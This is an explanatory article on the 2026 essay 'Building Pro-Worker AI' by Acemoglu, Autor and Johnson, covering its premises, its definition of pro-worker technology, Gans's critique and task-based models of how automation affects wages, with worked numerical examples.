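# Building Pro-Worker AI: the 2026 paper by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson

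## The February 2026 paper and the argument it makes

Pro-worker artificial intelligence is AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, three MIT economists, make the case for it in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026). They argue that AI could raise the value of human work as well as replace it, that companies invest too little in the first use, and that public policy can help correct this. They write mainly about the United States, though they see similar trends in pay and inequality across much of the industrialized world.

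The Hamilton Project, an economic policy program at the Brookings Institution, released *Building Pro-Worker AI* on 23 February 2026. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization through which American economists circulate new work, issued it the same month as Working Paper 34854. On 25 February, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson presented it at an online event, *AI + work* (2026), moderated by Natasha Sarin of Yale Law School. The paper is a policy essay with no experiment or new statistical model. Apart from a few calculations about the number and pay of taxi drivers, the authors rely on earlier research, much of it their own, and on real and imagined examples of AI tools.

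Acemoglu is an Institute Professor, MIT's highest faculty title, and works on political institutions, technology and growth. Autor is a labor economist known for showing, with Frank Levy and Richard Murnane in 2003, that computers took over routine tasks first. Johnson teaches entrepreneurship at MIT's business school and is a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. Acemoglu and Johnson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James A. Robinson of the University of Chicago. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) honored their "studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity", so the prize is not an endorsement of their views on AI.

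The authors thank the Hewlett Foundation, the Smith Richardson Foundation, and the James M. and Cathleen D. Stone Foundation for research support. The three economists also co-direct a research center that opened in November 2025 (MIT News, *Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work Launches*). A gift from the same Stone Foundation made the center possible (MIT Better World, *MIT Department of Economics to Launch James M. and Cathleen D. Stone Center*). Autor separately discloses support from a Google visiting fellows program, the NOMIS Foundation and Schmidt Sciences. It is hard to tell whether this funding might influence the authors' views, or in which direction, because the Stone gift supports work on inequality, while Google is one of the large AI developers, a group the authors criticize.

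Much of the argument predates the essay. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson had already contrasted an "automation path" with a "human-complementary path" in a 2023 policy memo, *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, and Acemoglu and Johnson's book *Power and Progress*, also from 2023, presents the direction of technology as a choice with winners and losers. The essay goes back to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider for the idea of partnership between people and computers, and quotes his *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) as a statement of its own vision. Licklider was less sure that the partnership would last. He called it "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and expected machines to outdo the brain at most of its work after an interim of perhaps 10 years or perhaps 500.

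### The worry the authors start from

The essay opens with an October 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 employed American adults about AI at work, reported in *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (2025). Fifty-two percent felt worried about how workplaces may use AI in the future and 36 percent felt hopeful (respondents could report both feelings). Thirty-two percent expected AI to leave them with fewer job opportunities in the long run, while only 6 percent expected more.

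Among workers who already use AI in their jobs, 42 percent expect fewer opportunities, compared with 30 percent of those who do not use it. Acemoglu and colleagues believe this difference rules out simple fear of the unknown as the explanation for workers' pessimism.

The authors leave out two figures that weaken that comparison, both from the detailed results in Pew Research Center's *Workers' views of AI use in the workplace*. AI users were also more likely than non-users to expect *more* opportunities, by 15 percent to 5. And 21 percent of non-users had never heard of AI in the workplace, so they could hardly have an opinion about its effect on them. Without this group, the 30 percent becomes about 38 percent (30 divided by 0.79), only four points below the figure for users. People who work with AI seem more convinced that it will affect their prospects, for better or worse. The survey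 gives much less support to the idea that experience with AI makes workers pessimistic, especially since users were younger and better educated than non-users and made up only 16 percent of workers.

General worry about AI and jobs, however, has grown. In June 2026, 71 percent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago*. The increase was largest among adults under 30, from 61 to 73 percent, according to Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The question was about jobs in general, so these numbers are not comparable with workers' views of their own prospects. By 2025, about one in five US workers used AI at work, according to eWeek's *1 in 5 US Workers Now Use AI on the Job*.

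The authors think the pessimism is understandable. They expect AI to automate core parts of customer service, marketing, driving, translation, coding and medical diagnosis, and to hurt more if this happens fast. The automation would also follow more than four decades in which American inequality rose and the pay of workers without a college degree grew slowly or, in some decades, fell.

### Tasks, automation and the labor share

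Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson analyze tasks instead of whole jobs to assess what AI might do to workers. A task is a unit of work that produces something of value and that either a person or a machine can do. A job is a bundle of tasks. A barista, for example, takes orders, makes coffee, takes payment and cleans the machine. They accept that one can define tasks broadly or narrowly, so "making coffee" could count as one task or be split into grinding, brewing and steaming milk. The approach is useful because a new machine often takes over part of a job and leaves the rest. An economist can then ask which tasks the machine now does and what the remaining ones are worth.

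Automation means moving a task from people to machines or software. If the café installs a screen on which customers order and pay, it automates two of the barista's tasks. It may still need as many baristas, because cheaper service may bring in more customers, and somebody still has to make their coffee. Automation also doesn't always raise productivity much. In their 2023 memo, Acemoglu and colleagues gave the example of the telephone menus that airlines and credit card companies put between callers and customer service staff. A firm may save money this way, but the gain in productivity is slight and the callers waste their time.

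The labor share is the part of the value produced in a firm, sector or country that goes to workers and not to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. For a single firm, the value in question is "value added", meaning its sales minus what it buys from other firms:

labor share = total pay of workers ÷ value added

Suppose the café adds $500,000 of value in a year and pays its staff $300,000, so its labor share is 60 percent. After it installs the screens, suppose value added rises to $600,000 and total pay to $312,000. The labor share is now 52 percent, even though the staff as a group earn more. A falling labor share therefore means that total pay has not kept up with the value produced, which can happen even when total pay rises.

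The authors report that the labor share of US national income fell from 58 percent in 1981 to 52 percent in 2016. In manufacturing, labor's share of value added fell from 74 to 46 percent. They connect both declines with automation, and they care about them because a small part of the population owns most of the capital. When the owners' share grows, so does the gap between the richest households and everyone else.

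Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson see nothing fundamentally wrong with automation: "What is wrong with automation? Nothing, fundamentally". They credit it with making it cheap and easy to measure one's own blood sugar, which once took real expertise, and they accept that it can raise wages even while it lowers the labor share. They say the right course is both to automate as much as possible and to build AI that works alongside people, but they object to the balance of effort between the two. They are much harsher about AI for workplace surveillance, which they call "far more pernicious". Their 2023 memo was sharper in tone, stating flatly that simply displacing workers "is never good for the labor market". Building Pro-Worker AI gives more room to the people who gain, such as consumers who pay less and newcomers who can enter an occupation once it demands less training.

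### The four premises

The case for pro-worker AI rests on four premises:

1. Technology that creates new tasks for human experts reliably raises the value of labor, and other kinds of technology do not.
2. AI can be a technology of this kind.
3. The market supplies too little of it.
4. Public policy can change that.

The case for government action depends on all of them. If the third is false, for instance, firms will build pro-worker AI without help, and if the fourth is false, government cannot fix the problem.

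The argument also needs a value judgment that making labor more valuable is worth giving up some other things people want. An AI tool that let untrained workers service aircraft would lower mechanics' pay, but it might also lower fares, which passengers would presumably welcome. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge in a note that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" do not always coincide, but they give reasons to put weight on the first. Most people depend on their work for a living, and research they cite links concentrated job loss to early death, family breakdown and drug abuse. They add that great concentrations of wealth strain democratic government.

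The word "reliably" matters in the first premise because Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson accept that other technologies can also help workers. A better tool, for example, may raise or lower a worker's pay, depending on how far prices fall as output grows. The authors argue that new tasks are different because they create demand for know-how that hardly anyone needed before, as the automobile did for the know-how of mechanics. If a technology counts as "new task-creating" only when it creates work that needs new expertise, then it increases the demand for expertise by definition. It still takes evidence to show whether such technologies appear often enough to offset automation, and whether the workers who lose their old tasks get the new ones.

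The second premise depends on a contrast between AI and earlier software. Conventional programs follow rules written in advance, so they suit routine tasks such as bookkeeping. Most of the work left for people calls for judgment. AI learns from examples and can handle messy information, so it can advise a nurse or an electrician about a case that no rulebook covers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also argue that software that replaces an expert must be right almost every time, whereas a tool that assists one can be useful even if it is much less reliable. A stethoscope, for example, helps a doctor make better diagnoses even though it does not give a perfect diagnosis itself.

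Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson raise the obvious objection that an AI good enough to advise an expert may soon be good enough to replace one. They reply that this will happen in some cases, but that in many more AI will do better as a collaborator. Their reply depends on the premise that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, is a long way off. They admit that they cannot rule out its early arrival, but think it foolish to plan as if it were certain. Of the four premises, the premise that AGI is distant is the most vulnerable to rapid AI progress.

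The third premise is that most of the effort in AI goes into automation and the pursuit of AGI, and that this reflects a market failure. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist for the first claim, and they rely on anecdotes and an informal assessment. The second claim is stronger, since firms might also neglect pro-worker tools because the tools work badly or earn less. They consider that possibility but doubt that it fully explains the neglect. They blame the incentives of the firms that buy AI and of those that develop it, along with an ideology among AI researchers that treats AGI as the highest goal.

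They express different degrees of certainty about this in the two versions of the essay. In the Hamilton Project's abstract, these failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI; in the NBER abstract, they "may lead to underinvestment". Acemoglu did not hedge at the February event, where he said that AI has tremendous potential to create new tasks, but "this is not the direction that AI is going" (The Hamilton Project, *Event recap—AI + work*, 2026).

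For the fourth premise, the authors offer nine policy directions, ranging from public spending on health care and education to taxes, antitrust enforcement and occupational licenses. This time the wording is more cautious in the Hamilton version, where the directions "might reshape incentives", than in the NBER version, where they "would change incentives". The authors' aims are fairly limited in any case. Acemoglu told the audience that the effort would not work if left to government alone, and that researchers inside the AI industry would also have to change their priorities. Autor spoke of steering the technology "modestly" in a socially beneficial direction, "to the degree we can".

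## What "pro-worker" means and why expertise must be scarce to pay

All four premises depend on which technologies count as pro-worker. Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it expands what workers can do (the capability condition) and their know-how becomes worth more as a result (the value condition).

A technology can meet one condition and fail the other. Satellite navigation lets a newcomer drive passengers around a strange city, but it makes a veteran driver's knowledge of the streets worth less. Bookkeeping software, by contrast, took over simple tasks that accounting clerks already did, and the pay of the remaining clerks rose. The one-page summary, *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), leaves out the capability condition and defines pro-worker technologies as those "that make human skills and expertise more valuable". Bookkeeping software seems to fit that wording, but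 it probably does not meet the full definition.

Neither version specifies whose expertise has to gain value. This matters because a tool that helps beginners often hurts the experts they compete with.

### Skills, expertise and scarcity

Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish skills from expertise. Skills are broad capabilities such as analytical reasoning, leadership or dexterity. They are useful in many kinds of work, so they tend to keep their value, though physical strength is probably worth less in the United States than it used to be. Expertise is the specific know-how a task requires, such as welding, baking or translating. It applies mainly within a narrow field, so a new technology can quickly create or destroy its value.

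*Building Pro-Worker AI* uses translators as its example of workers whose expertise is losing value. Knowing a foreign language is a fairly broad skill, and Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson expect it to remain useful. But AI now translates well and cheaply, which threatens the market value of translation as a specific expertise. Employment of professional translators in the United States has fallen modestly, and forecasters expect it to fall further. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think the best translators will probably still find work on books and in diplomacy, so the occupation may end up smaller, more specialized and better paid.

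"Building Pro-Worker AI" gives data science as an example of expertise that gained value. Hardly anyone needed it before companies began to collect very large amounts of data, and US statistical agencies recognized the occupation only in 2018. By 2024 the country had 246,000 data scientists, with median pay of $113,000.

Expertise commands high pay only if some valuable activity requires it and few people have it. School crossing guards, and the flaggers who direct traffic around construction sites, typically earn around $40,000 a year. Air traffic controllers, who in a sense do the same job for aircraft, earn about $145,000. Both jobs protect lives, so the need for the work can't alone explain the difference in pay. But almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while a controller needs two to four years of college-level classes and then thousands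 of hours of apprenticeship. An airport short of controllers could not use crossing guards to fill in, while a school short of guards could train parents, teachers or even air traffic controllers.

Scarce expertise is also worth nothing if nobody needs it. Few people today can operate a keypunch, the machine office clerks once used to record data on cards, but no office will pay them for it.

Acemoglu and colleagues accept that minimum wages, collective bargaining and social norms also affect pay. Rules can create scarcity too. Before ride-hailing apps, many American cities required each taxi to have a medallion, a permit they issued in limited numbers. A technology that bypasses the permit requirement lowers drivers' pay in much the same way as one that makes their know-how common.

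### How automation changes the value of expertise

Much of this reasoning comes from work by Autor and Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT. Their 2025 paper *Expertise* explains why the same kind of automation can raise pay in one occupation and lower it in another.

In their model, every task has a level between 0 and 1 according to how much expertise it requires. A worker with expertise *e* can do any task up to that level and none above it. Everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its tasks that machines don't do. Each occupation also includes some simple tasks that anyone can do but machines cannot. If the hardest task in an occupation is at level *h*, and machines can do expert tasks up to level *m*, a worker can enter the occupation when

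h ≤ max(e, m)

Suppose an occupation's hardest task requires an expertise level of 0.5, and machines can do tasks up to 0.3. A worker at 0.4 cannot enter. If machines improve to 0.45, the people already in the occupation benefit, because machines do more of the easier work while less expert workers still can't do the hardest task. Once machines reach 0.5, only the simple tasks remain, so anyone can enter and pay falls to the level of other jobs that need no expertise. In this model, automation always increases total output but always leaves some workers worse off.

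Lecture slides from MIT (2026) apply the idea to an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks:

| Tasks that machines take over | Productivity | Expertise the remaining work requires | Employment | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most expert ones | Up | Down | Up | Flat or down |
| The least expert ones | Up | Up | Flat or down | Up |

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks fit this pattern. Computers took over routine tasks in both occupations. For accounting clerks, these were mostly the easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, leaving the problem-solving. Their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 in 1980 to $18.17 in 2018, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. For inventory clerks, the routine tasks were the harder ones, such as computing prices, leaving mostly counting, stocking and weighing. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while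 their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

To test the theory more widely, Autor and Thompson measured how much expertise tasks require. They used the wording of official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018, assuming that expert tasks are hard to describe without expert words. Their measure treats a word as expert if it is rare in ordinary reading and appears mostly in one subject, so "luminance" scores much higher than "color". They then used a language model to match descriptions with similar meanings and identified which tasks each of 303 occupations had lost, kept and gained. The measure is rough, and vague phrases such as "improve efficiency" give some executives misleadingly low scores. But it accounts for about a third of the variation in pay between occupations in 1980 and about half in 2018.

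Relative to other occupations, those whose required expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation had pay about 1.8 percent higher and employment about 5 percent lower, which implies that their total wage bill shrank by about 3 percent. Occupations whose number of tasks grew by 10 percent had pay about 3 percent higher and employment about 14 percent higher.

These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also ran a test that comes closer to showing cause and effect. They calculated how the expertise required in each occupation would have changed if all its routine tasks in 1977 had disappeared, and used this to predict what happened over the next four decades. Pay rose where the routine tasks had been the easy part of the job and fell where they had been the expert part. The evidence on employment is weaker, because the effect is indistinguishable from zero when the test includes every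 occupation. It becomes clear only when they drop four occupations where employment collapsed, including telephone operators.

Autor and Thompson also can't say with confidence how much of the change in pay went to people who stayed in an occupation and how much reflects different people entering it. Average pay in an occupation is therefore an imperfect guide to what a particular worker's expertise is worth. They describe the evidence as "illustrative rather than definitive", and it ends in 2018, before the current generation of AI.

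The results still suggest that expertise can become more valuable in two different ways. An occupation can gain new tasks, which increases demand for its workers, or lose its easy tasks, which leaves fewer people qualified to do it. Autor and Thompson (2026) note in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the higher requirements push out less expert workers. It seems strange to call a technology pro-worker when it raises the value of expertise by shutting some workers out.

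### Gans's objection

The economist Joshua Gans criticized the definition in a blog post titled *WTF is pro-worker AI*. He also hopes that technology will make incomes more equal, and he mildly prefers technologies that raise labor's share of income. But he argues that the two halves of the definition conflict. A pro-worker technology has to expand what workers can do, but an ability becomes less scarce when many more people have it, and Autor himself says expertise must be scarce to be valuable.

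Gans's main example is education. When few people could read and write, literate people earned a large premium, which mostly disappeared once schools taught everyone. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI tools that help less expert workers do experts' tasks are not clearly pro-worker. By the same reasoning, universal education would not be clearly pro-worker either, and Gans doubts that anyone, including the three authors, believes that.

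He also points out that protecting scarcity can sometimes increase workers' total income, just as a monopoly can earn more than a competitive industry. But it can also reduce that income. Suppose 100 technicians earn $80,000 each, and a new tool lets 50 people who earn $40,000 elsewhere join the trade, which pushes the trade's pay down to $60,000. The newcomers gain $1 million a year in total, and the original technicians lose $2 million. If 150 people join at the same final pay, the newcomers gain $3 million, which is more than the original technicians lose. The market value of the technicians' expertise falls by the same amount in both cases, so both count the same under the definition.

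A week after the essay came out, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, took up Gans's critique in a blog post. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) calls the problem a "basic contradiction". That is too strong, because the value of expertise depends on demand as well as supply. If demand for a capability grows faster than the number of people who have it, the capability can spread and still become more valuable. The number of data scientists grew from almost none to 246,000, and they were still well paid in 2024. The finding that pay and employment both rose in occupations that gained tasks also shows that the two conditions can go together.

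New expertise is the most likely to be scarce, since hardly anyone has it at first. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarizes research by Autor and three co-authors, who find that new kinds of work pay more because they require novel and scarce expertise. But new work doesn't always require scarce expertise. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of Amazon, which created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery. The work was arguably new, but people could learn it quickly, so the pay was low.

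Scarcity also fades as more people learn the new expertise. Acemoglu and colleagues concede this when they discuss an imagined AI tool that trains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft. The first trainees would have almost no competition, but a few years later they would be the established experts, and a better version of the tool would bring in competitors. Acemoglu and colleagues write that this "worries us less" because most people dislike competition in practice. That is reasonable, but they could say the same to veteran aircraft mechanics when an AI tool helps beginners do their work today. Instead, they count that competition as a reason not to call a tool unambiguously pro-worker.

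Their other reply rests on their distinction between "pro-worker" and "socially desirable". On this view, universal education could help some workers and hurt others, and still be an excellent idea. They clearly don't want to keep capabilities scarce for their own sake, since they also favor looser occupational licensing, which would let more people compete with established professionals.

I think this answers the charge of contradiction but not the whole objection. "Pro-worker" sounds like it means "good for workers", and the authors want governments to encourage technologies that qualify. If mass literacy doesn't clearly qualify, the label is a poor guide to what helps workers as a group. Gans is also right that the label is hard to apply in advance. Whether a tool makes expertise more valuable depends on how many people enter the occupation and how much more customers buy, and nobody knows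 either while the tool is still in development.

### A strict test and a looser one

Acemoglu and colleagues make the label "pro-worker" harder to apply by using two tests. They sort technologies into five categories and call only those that create new tasks "unambiguously pro-worker", meaning that these technologies create "only winners". Later, their main criterion is that a technology makes skills and expertise "more useful rather than less necessary".

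Very few technologies pass the strict test. The best example in "Building Pro-Worker AI" is fiber-optic cabling, which created a need for electricians who could plan and install it. Even technologies that create a great deal of new work usually harm some workers, as the automobile did when it ended most coachmen's work. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson acknowledge that most real technologies combine several categories, and that their spacecraft tool, which passes because there are almost no existing experts for it to harm, may be a rare case.

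Many more tools pass the looser test. A stethoscope makes a doctor's expertise more useful, whether or not it creates a new task. A word processor does the same for a screenwriter, although the authors classify word processors as an automation technology, a category they mark as "not pro-worker". Unlike the stricter test, the looser one doesn't guarantee anything about pay, since a tool that makes workers more useful can still lower their pay if prices fall far enough.

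Acemoglu gave a definition close to the looser test in *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler recorded on 15 July. When the economist Tyler Cowen asked what pro-worker AI would mean for regulation, Acemoglu described it as AI that lets workers do "new or more sophisticated things" by giving them information and expanding their problem-solving and expertise. His examples were nurses, journalists and electricians who can now do much more. He excluded automation, narrowly construed.

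This explanation includes the capability condition but not the value condition. It avoids Gans's objection, because a tool that lets nurses do some of what doctors do would qualify even if it reduced doctors' pay. But it also doesn't support the claim that pro-worker technology reliably makes labor more valuable, which made the strict test attractive.

Acemoglu also told Cowen that he had never wanted a regulator to decide which AI is pro-worker and allow only that. As in February, he gave public policy only a supporting role. An imprecise definition does less harm if nobody has to enforce it. But a government that offers grants or tax breaks for pro-worker AI would still need a way to identify it.

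### Good for workers, consumers or employment

Ride-hailing apps such as Uber show why Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson distinguish "pro-worker" from other kinds of benefit. Thompson told MIT Sloan that taxi drivers' deep knowledge of local streets was once "a real differentiator". With the apps, drivers needed neither that knowledge nor a medallion, so almost any adult with a car, a smartphone and a license could compete. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that taxi drivers and chauffeurs earned 67 percent of the average American worker's income in 2000 and 55 percent in 2018. They say the number of drivers grew by around 60 percent over the same period, but the counts in their endnote, 288,971 and 780,371, imply growth of 170 percent.

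On those counts, the combined income of all drivers more than doubled relative to the average worker's income. Drivers would have earned some of this in other jobs, but the newcomers presumably thought driving was better than their alternatives. The apps were good for consumers and for employment in the occupation, and possibly for workers as a whole. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson still don't call them pro-worker, because the apps made drivers' expertise a commodity and reduced their wages. Bookkeeping software had the opposite pattern, with higher pay for the remaining clerks but fewer jobs.

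Driverless taxis may be even better for passengers, including workers who commute in them, because they could be safer, more convenient and perhaps cheaper. But they could eliminate the drivers' jobs. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson note that any gain in productivity must go to some combination of workers, firms and consumers. Their definition of "pro-worker" is meant to identify the cases where workers are likely to get part of the gain, whatever its total size.

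In the extreme case, an AI tool might let anyone do any job without training or judgment. The authors say such a tool "would have many virtues", and it would expand people's capabilities more than anything they propose. But they would not call it pro-worker, because if everyone could do every job, nobody's expertise would be scarce enough to pay.

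## Five kinds of technology and their effects on wages

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson sort technologies into five categories by how they change the work that people and machines do. Four of the categories come from *Tasks at work*, a 2025 handbook chapter by Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo that derives mathematically how each kind of technology affects wages. *Building Pro-Worker AI* adds the fifth, expertise-leveling, and illustrates the other four with the work of electricians.

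A labor-augmenting technology makes workers more effective at tasks they already do. An electrician who swaps a hand-operated cable stripper for an electric one finishes an installation sooner. A capital-augmenting technology, such as a lighter, faster model of the electric stripper, makes a machine better or cheaper at what it already does. The essay's example of automation is a robot that installs cable on building sites. A new task-creating technology gives people work that did not exist before. Ethernet networks, fiber-optic cable, and heating and lighting systems that detect whether anyone is in the room created a need for people who could plan, install and maintain them.

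An expertise-leveling technology lets less expert workers do tasks previously reserved for more expert ones. The essay's example is the pulse oximeter, a sensor that lets a medical technician quickly read the oxygen level in a patient's blood.

| Category | Example | Output per hour | Value of expertise | Labor share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces hand stripper | Up | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
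| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric stripper | Up | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Cable-installing robot | Up | Down | Down | No |
| New task-creating | Ethernet, fiber optics, occupancy sensing | Up | Up | Up | Yes, unambiguously |
| Expertise-leveling | Pulse oximeter | Up | Up for newcomers, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |

All five kinds of technology raise productivity, so whether each is pro-worker depends on who gets the gain. Gans guesses that a normal person would call three of them pro-worker: labor-augmenting, expertise-leveling and new task-creating. "Building Pro-Worker AI" chooses only new task-creating technology and explains why in words. A small mathematical model makes it easier to see which of these classifications follow from the definitions and which need further assumptions.

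### An economy with 100 tasks

In a simple example, an economy produces everything by completing 100 tasks and spends the same amount on each. If a task becomes cheaper, buyers use proportionally more of it, so it still takes 1 percent of total spending. People do 60 of the tasks and machines do 40, so people receive 60 percent of the spending, which is the labor share.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, start from the fact that the total wage bill equals value added times the labor share. Dividing by the number of workers gives

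average wage = labor share × output per worker

If output per worker is $100,000, the average wage is $60,000.

Now suppose machines take over 6 of the 60 human tasks. The labor share falls to 54 percent. If output per worker stayed the same, the average wage would fall by 10 percent, to $54,000. The average wage rises above $60,000 only if output per worker grows by more than 11.1 percent, to over $111,111 (60,000 ÷ 0.54). Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of tasks the displacement effect. Automation also lets the economy produce more, which increases demand for the work people still do. They call this the productivity effect.

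New tasks have the opposite effect on the labor share, known as the reinstatement effect. If 6 new human tasks replace 6 that machines used to do, the labor share rises to 66 percent. The average wage rises by 10 percent, to $66,000, even if output doesn't grow, and any growth in output raises it further.

Augmenting technologies leave the number of human tasks unchanged. Suppose a better tool doubles what people can produce in one of their tasks. The task gets cheaper, buyers use more of it, and it still accounts for 1 percent of spending. The labor share stays at 60 percent, and the average wage rises in line with output. With the same workers and machines, output and the average wage both grow by only about 0.7 percent, because the tool improves one task in a hundred.

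### How much does automation raise output?

Growth of 11.1 percent seems like a lot to get from automating 6 tasks. Whether automation can produce that much depends on how much cheaper the machines are than workers and how easily firms can get more machines.

Suppose the machines can do the 6 tasks for 30 percent less than workers at current prices. If the economy has a fixed stock of machines, it has to spread them over 46 tasks instead of 40, and output per worker rises by only 1.4 percent. The average wage falls by almost 9 percent. If firms can instead buy as many machines as they like at a constant price, the stock of machines grows by about a third and output per worker by 15.6 percent. Much of the extra output pays for the extra machines, but the average wage still rises by 4 percent.

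| Change | Labor share | Output per worker | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Machines take over 6 tasks, output unchanged | 54% | $100,000 | $54,000 |
| Machines take over 6 tasks at 30% lower cost, fixed stock of machines | 54% | $101,400 | $54,800 |
| Machines take over 6 tasks at 30% lower cost, unlimited machines | 54% | $115,600 | $62,400 |
| 6 new human tasks replace 6 machine tasks, output unchanged | 66% | $100,000 | $66,000 |

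Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo assume an unlimited supply of machines, competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Under these assumptions, automation always raises the average wage as long as the machines are cheaper than the workers they replace. Unlimited supply is a more plausible assumption in the long run than in the first years after an invention, when firms are still building the machines.

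But the gain can be very small. If the machines save only 2 percent, the average wage rises by about 0.2 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies" and argue that they threaten workers more than brilliant ones do, because they displace just as many people and add little output. Their example is automated customer service. The same machine also saves more where wages are high. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this might explain why automation seems to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States, since production workers were becoming scarce in those three countries as the population aged.

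Average pay can also rise while some workers lose a lot. Suppose office workers and builders each do 30 of the 60 human tasks, earn the same, and cannot do each other's work. Machines then take over 6 of the office tasks. If the machines are 30 percent cheaper and in unlimited supply, builders' pay rises by about 15 percent and office workers' pay falls by about 8 percent. The machines would have to be about two-thirds cheaper than office workers for office workers' pay not to fall. If each group could do the other's work equally well, displaced office workers would compete for building tasks until everyone's pay had risen by the same 4 percent.

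According to the chapter, automation lowers a group's real wage when the lost tasks belong mostly to that group, its members can't easily take over other people's tasks, and the cost savings are limited. Savings can be quite large and still count as limited, as in the example of the office workers. Automation can also hurt people whose own tasks are safe, if displaced workers compete for their jobs. The chapter uses this to explain how automating middle-skilled work can lower wages at the bottom.

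The assumption of equal spending on every task is probably unrealistic. The chapter treats tasks as complements, meaning that producers need all of them and can't easily use more of a cheap one to make up for less of an expensive one. When machines make a task cheaper, its share of total spending therefore falls, leaving more for the tasks people do. Economists measure how easily producers can substitute one task for another with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 when spending on each task stays constant as prices change. If it were 0.5, machines that cost 30 percent less would reduce the labor share by about 5 points instead of 6.

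The model also assumes that everyone stays employed, so all of the adjustment happens through pay. In practice, some workers would probably lose their jobs. The model has only one industry, but automation in one industry can shift spending toward another where workers get a larger or smaller share of the value. It also assumes that firms automate only to cut real costs. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson note that firms can also automate to weaken workers' bargaining power, which raises profits and lowers pay without increasing output.

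### Why a better tool can reduce pay

Augmentation raises output and leaves the labor share unchanged, but the essay calls its effect on workers ambiguous because workers who get the better tool may produce more than their customers want to buy.

Suppose the electricians in a town work 1,000 hours a week and install 10 meters of cable an hour. A new tool raises this to 20 meters. Cabling gets cheaper, and customers respond by buying half as much again, 15,000 meters a week instead of 10,000. The hours of work follow from

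hours = quantity customers buy ÷ output per hour

which gives 750 hours, a quarter less than before. Some electricians have to find other work or accept lower pay. If demand had doubled, the hours would have stayed the same, and if it had tripled, they would have grown by half. The economy with equal spending on every task is the borderline case, because customers who spend the same total at half the price buy exactly twice as much.

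A real cable stripper would have a much smaller effect, since electricians do many other things. If stripping cable takes a tenth of their time, a tool that doubles the speed of stripping saves only 5 percent of their hours.

Other people benefit even when the electricians don't. Cheaper cabling makes buildings cheaper, which increases demand for plumbers and roofers. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo find that when tasks are complements, the gains from labor-augmenting technology go mostly to workers other than those it makes more productive. They therefore argue against calling every technology that works with people "augmenting", as if that guaranteed higher wages. This warning seems useful for AI products, which companies often describe as augmenting.

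The result changes for a technology that makes a group of workers better at everything, including tasks they don't currently do. Examples are hard to find, but the chapter suggests devices that improve the sight of visually impaired workers. These workers could then compete for tasks that other people do now, which would tend to raise their pay and lower the pay of others. Such improvements don't seem to have mattered much for inequality. In US data for 1980 to 2016, the chapter's measures of them explain no more than a few percentage points of the differences in wage growth between groups of workers.

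The chapter and the essay seem to disagree about capital-augmenting technology. The essay calls its effect on workers ambiguous, while the chapter concludes that making machines better at tasks they already do always raises real wages. The difference comes mostly from the examples. The chapter's example is inventory software that replaces an older system. Software already did the work, so a better version makes products cheaper without taking work from anyone. The essay's example is an electric wire stripper that electricians use, so a faster model has the same effect as any other tool that speeds up electricians. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson say that the two kinds of augmentation are "not fundamentally distinct" for their purposes, and add in a note that labor as a whole can gain from better machines even when the workers directly affected lose.

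Machines that improve at everything threaten workers more, because they become competitive at tasks people still do. AI poses this risk because a new model is often better at many things at once. An upgrade to a system that transcribes customers' phone calls is capital-augmenting if the system still only transcribes, but it is automation if the system becomes good enough to answer the calls.

### Saving labor or commodifying expertise

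The 100-task model counts all tasks equally, regardless of difficulty. Losing 6 tasks that anyone can do reduces the labor share by the same 6 points as losing 6 that take years to learn, but the effects on workers are very different. If installing cable requires training and a certificate, a robot that does it makes both nearly worthless for that work, whereas workers have little expertise to lose if a beginner can learn it in a few hours.

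Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson illustrate the difference with Hollywood screenwriters, an example they credit to the economist Anna Salomons. Word processors automated part of typing and editing scripts, and screenwriters welcomed them. AI can also produce text faster, but screenwriters resisted it, including in the 2023 Writers Guild strike. Studios pay screenwriters for their ability to craft stories, and word processors did not make that ability less scarce. AI that can write a passable story commodifies the writers' expertise by giving studios a cheap substitute.

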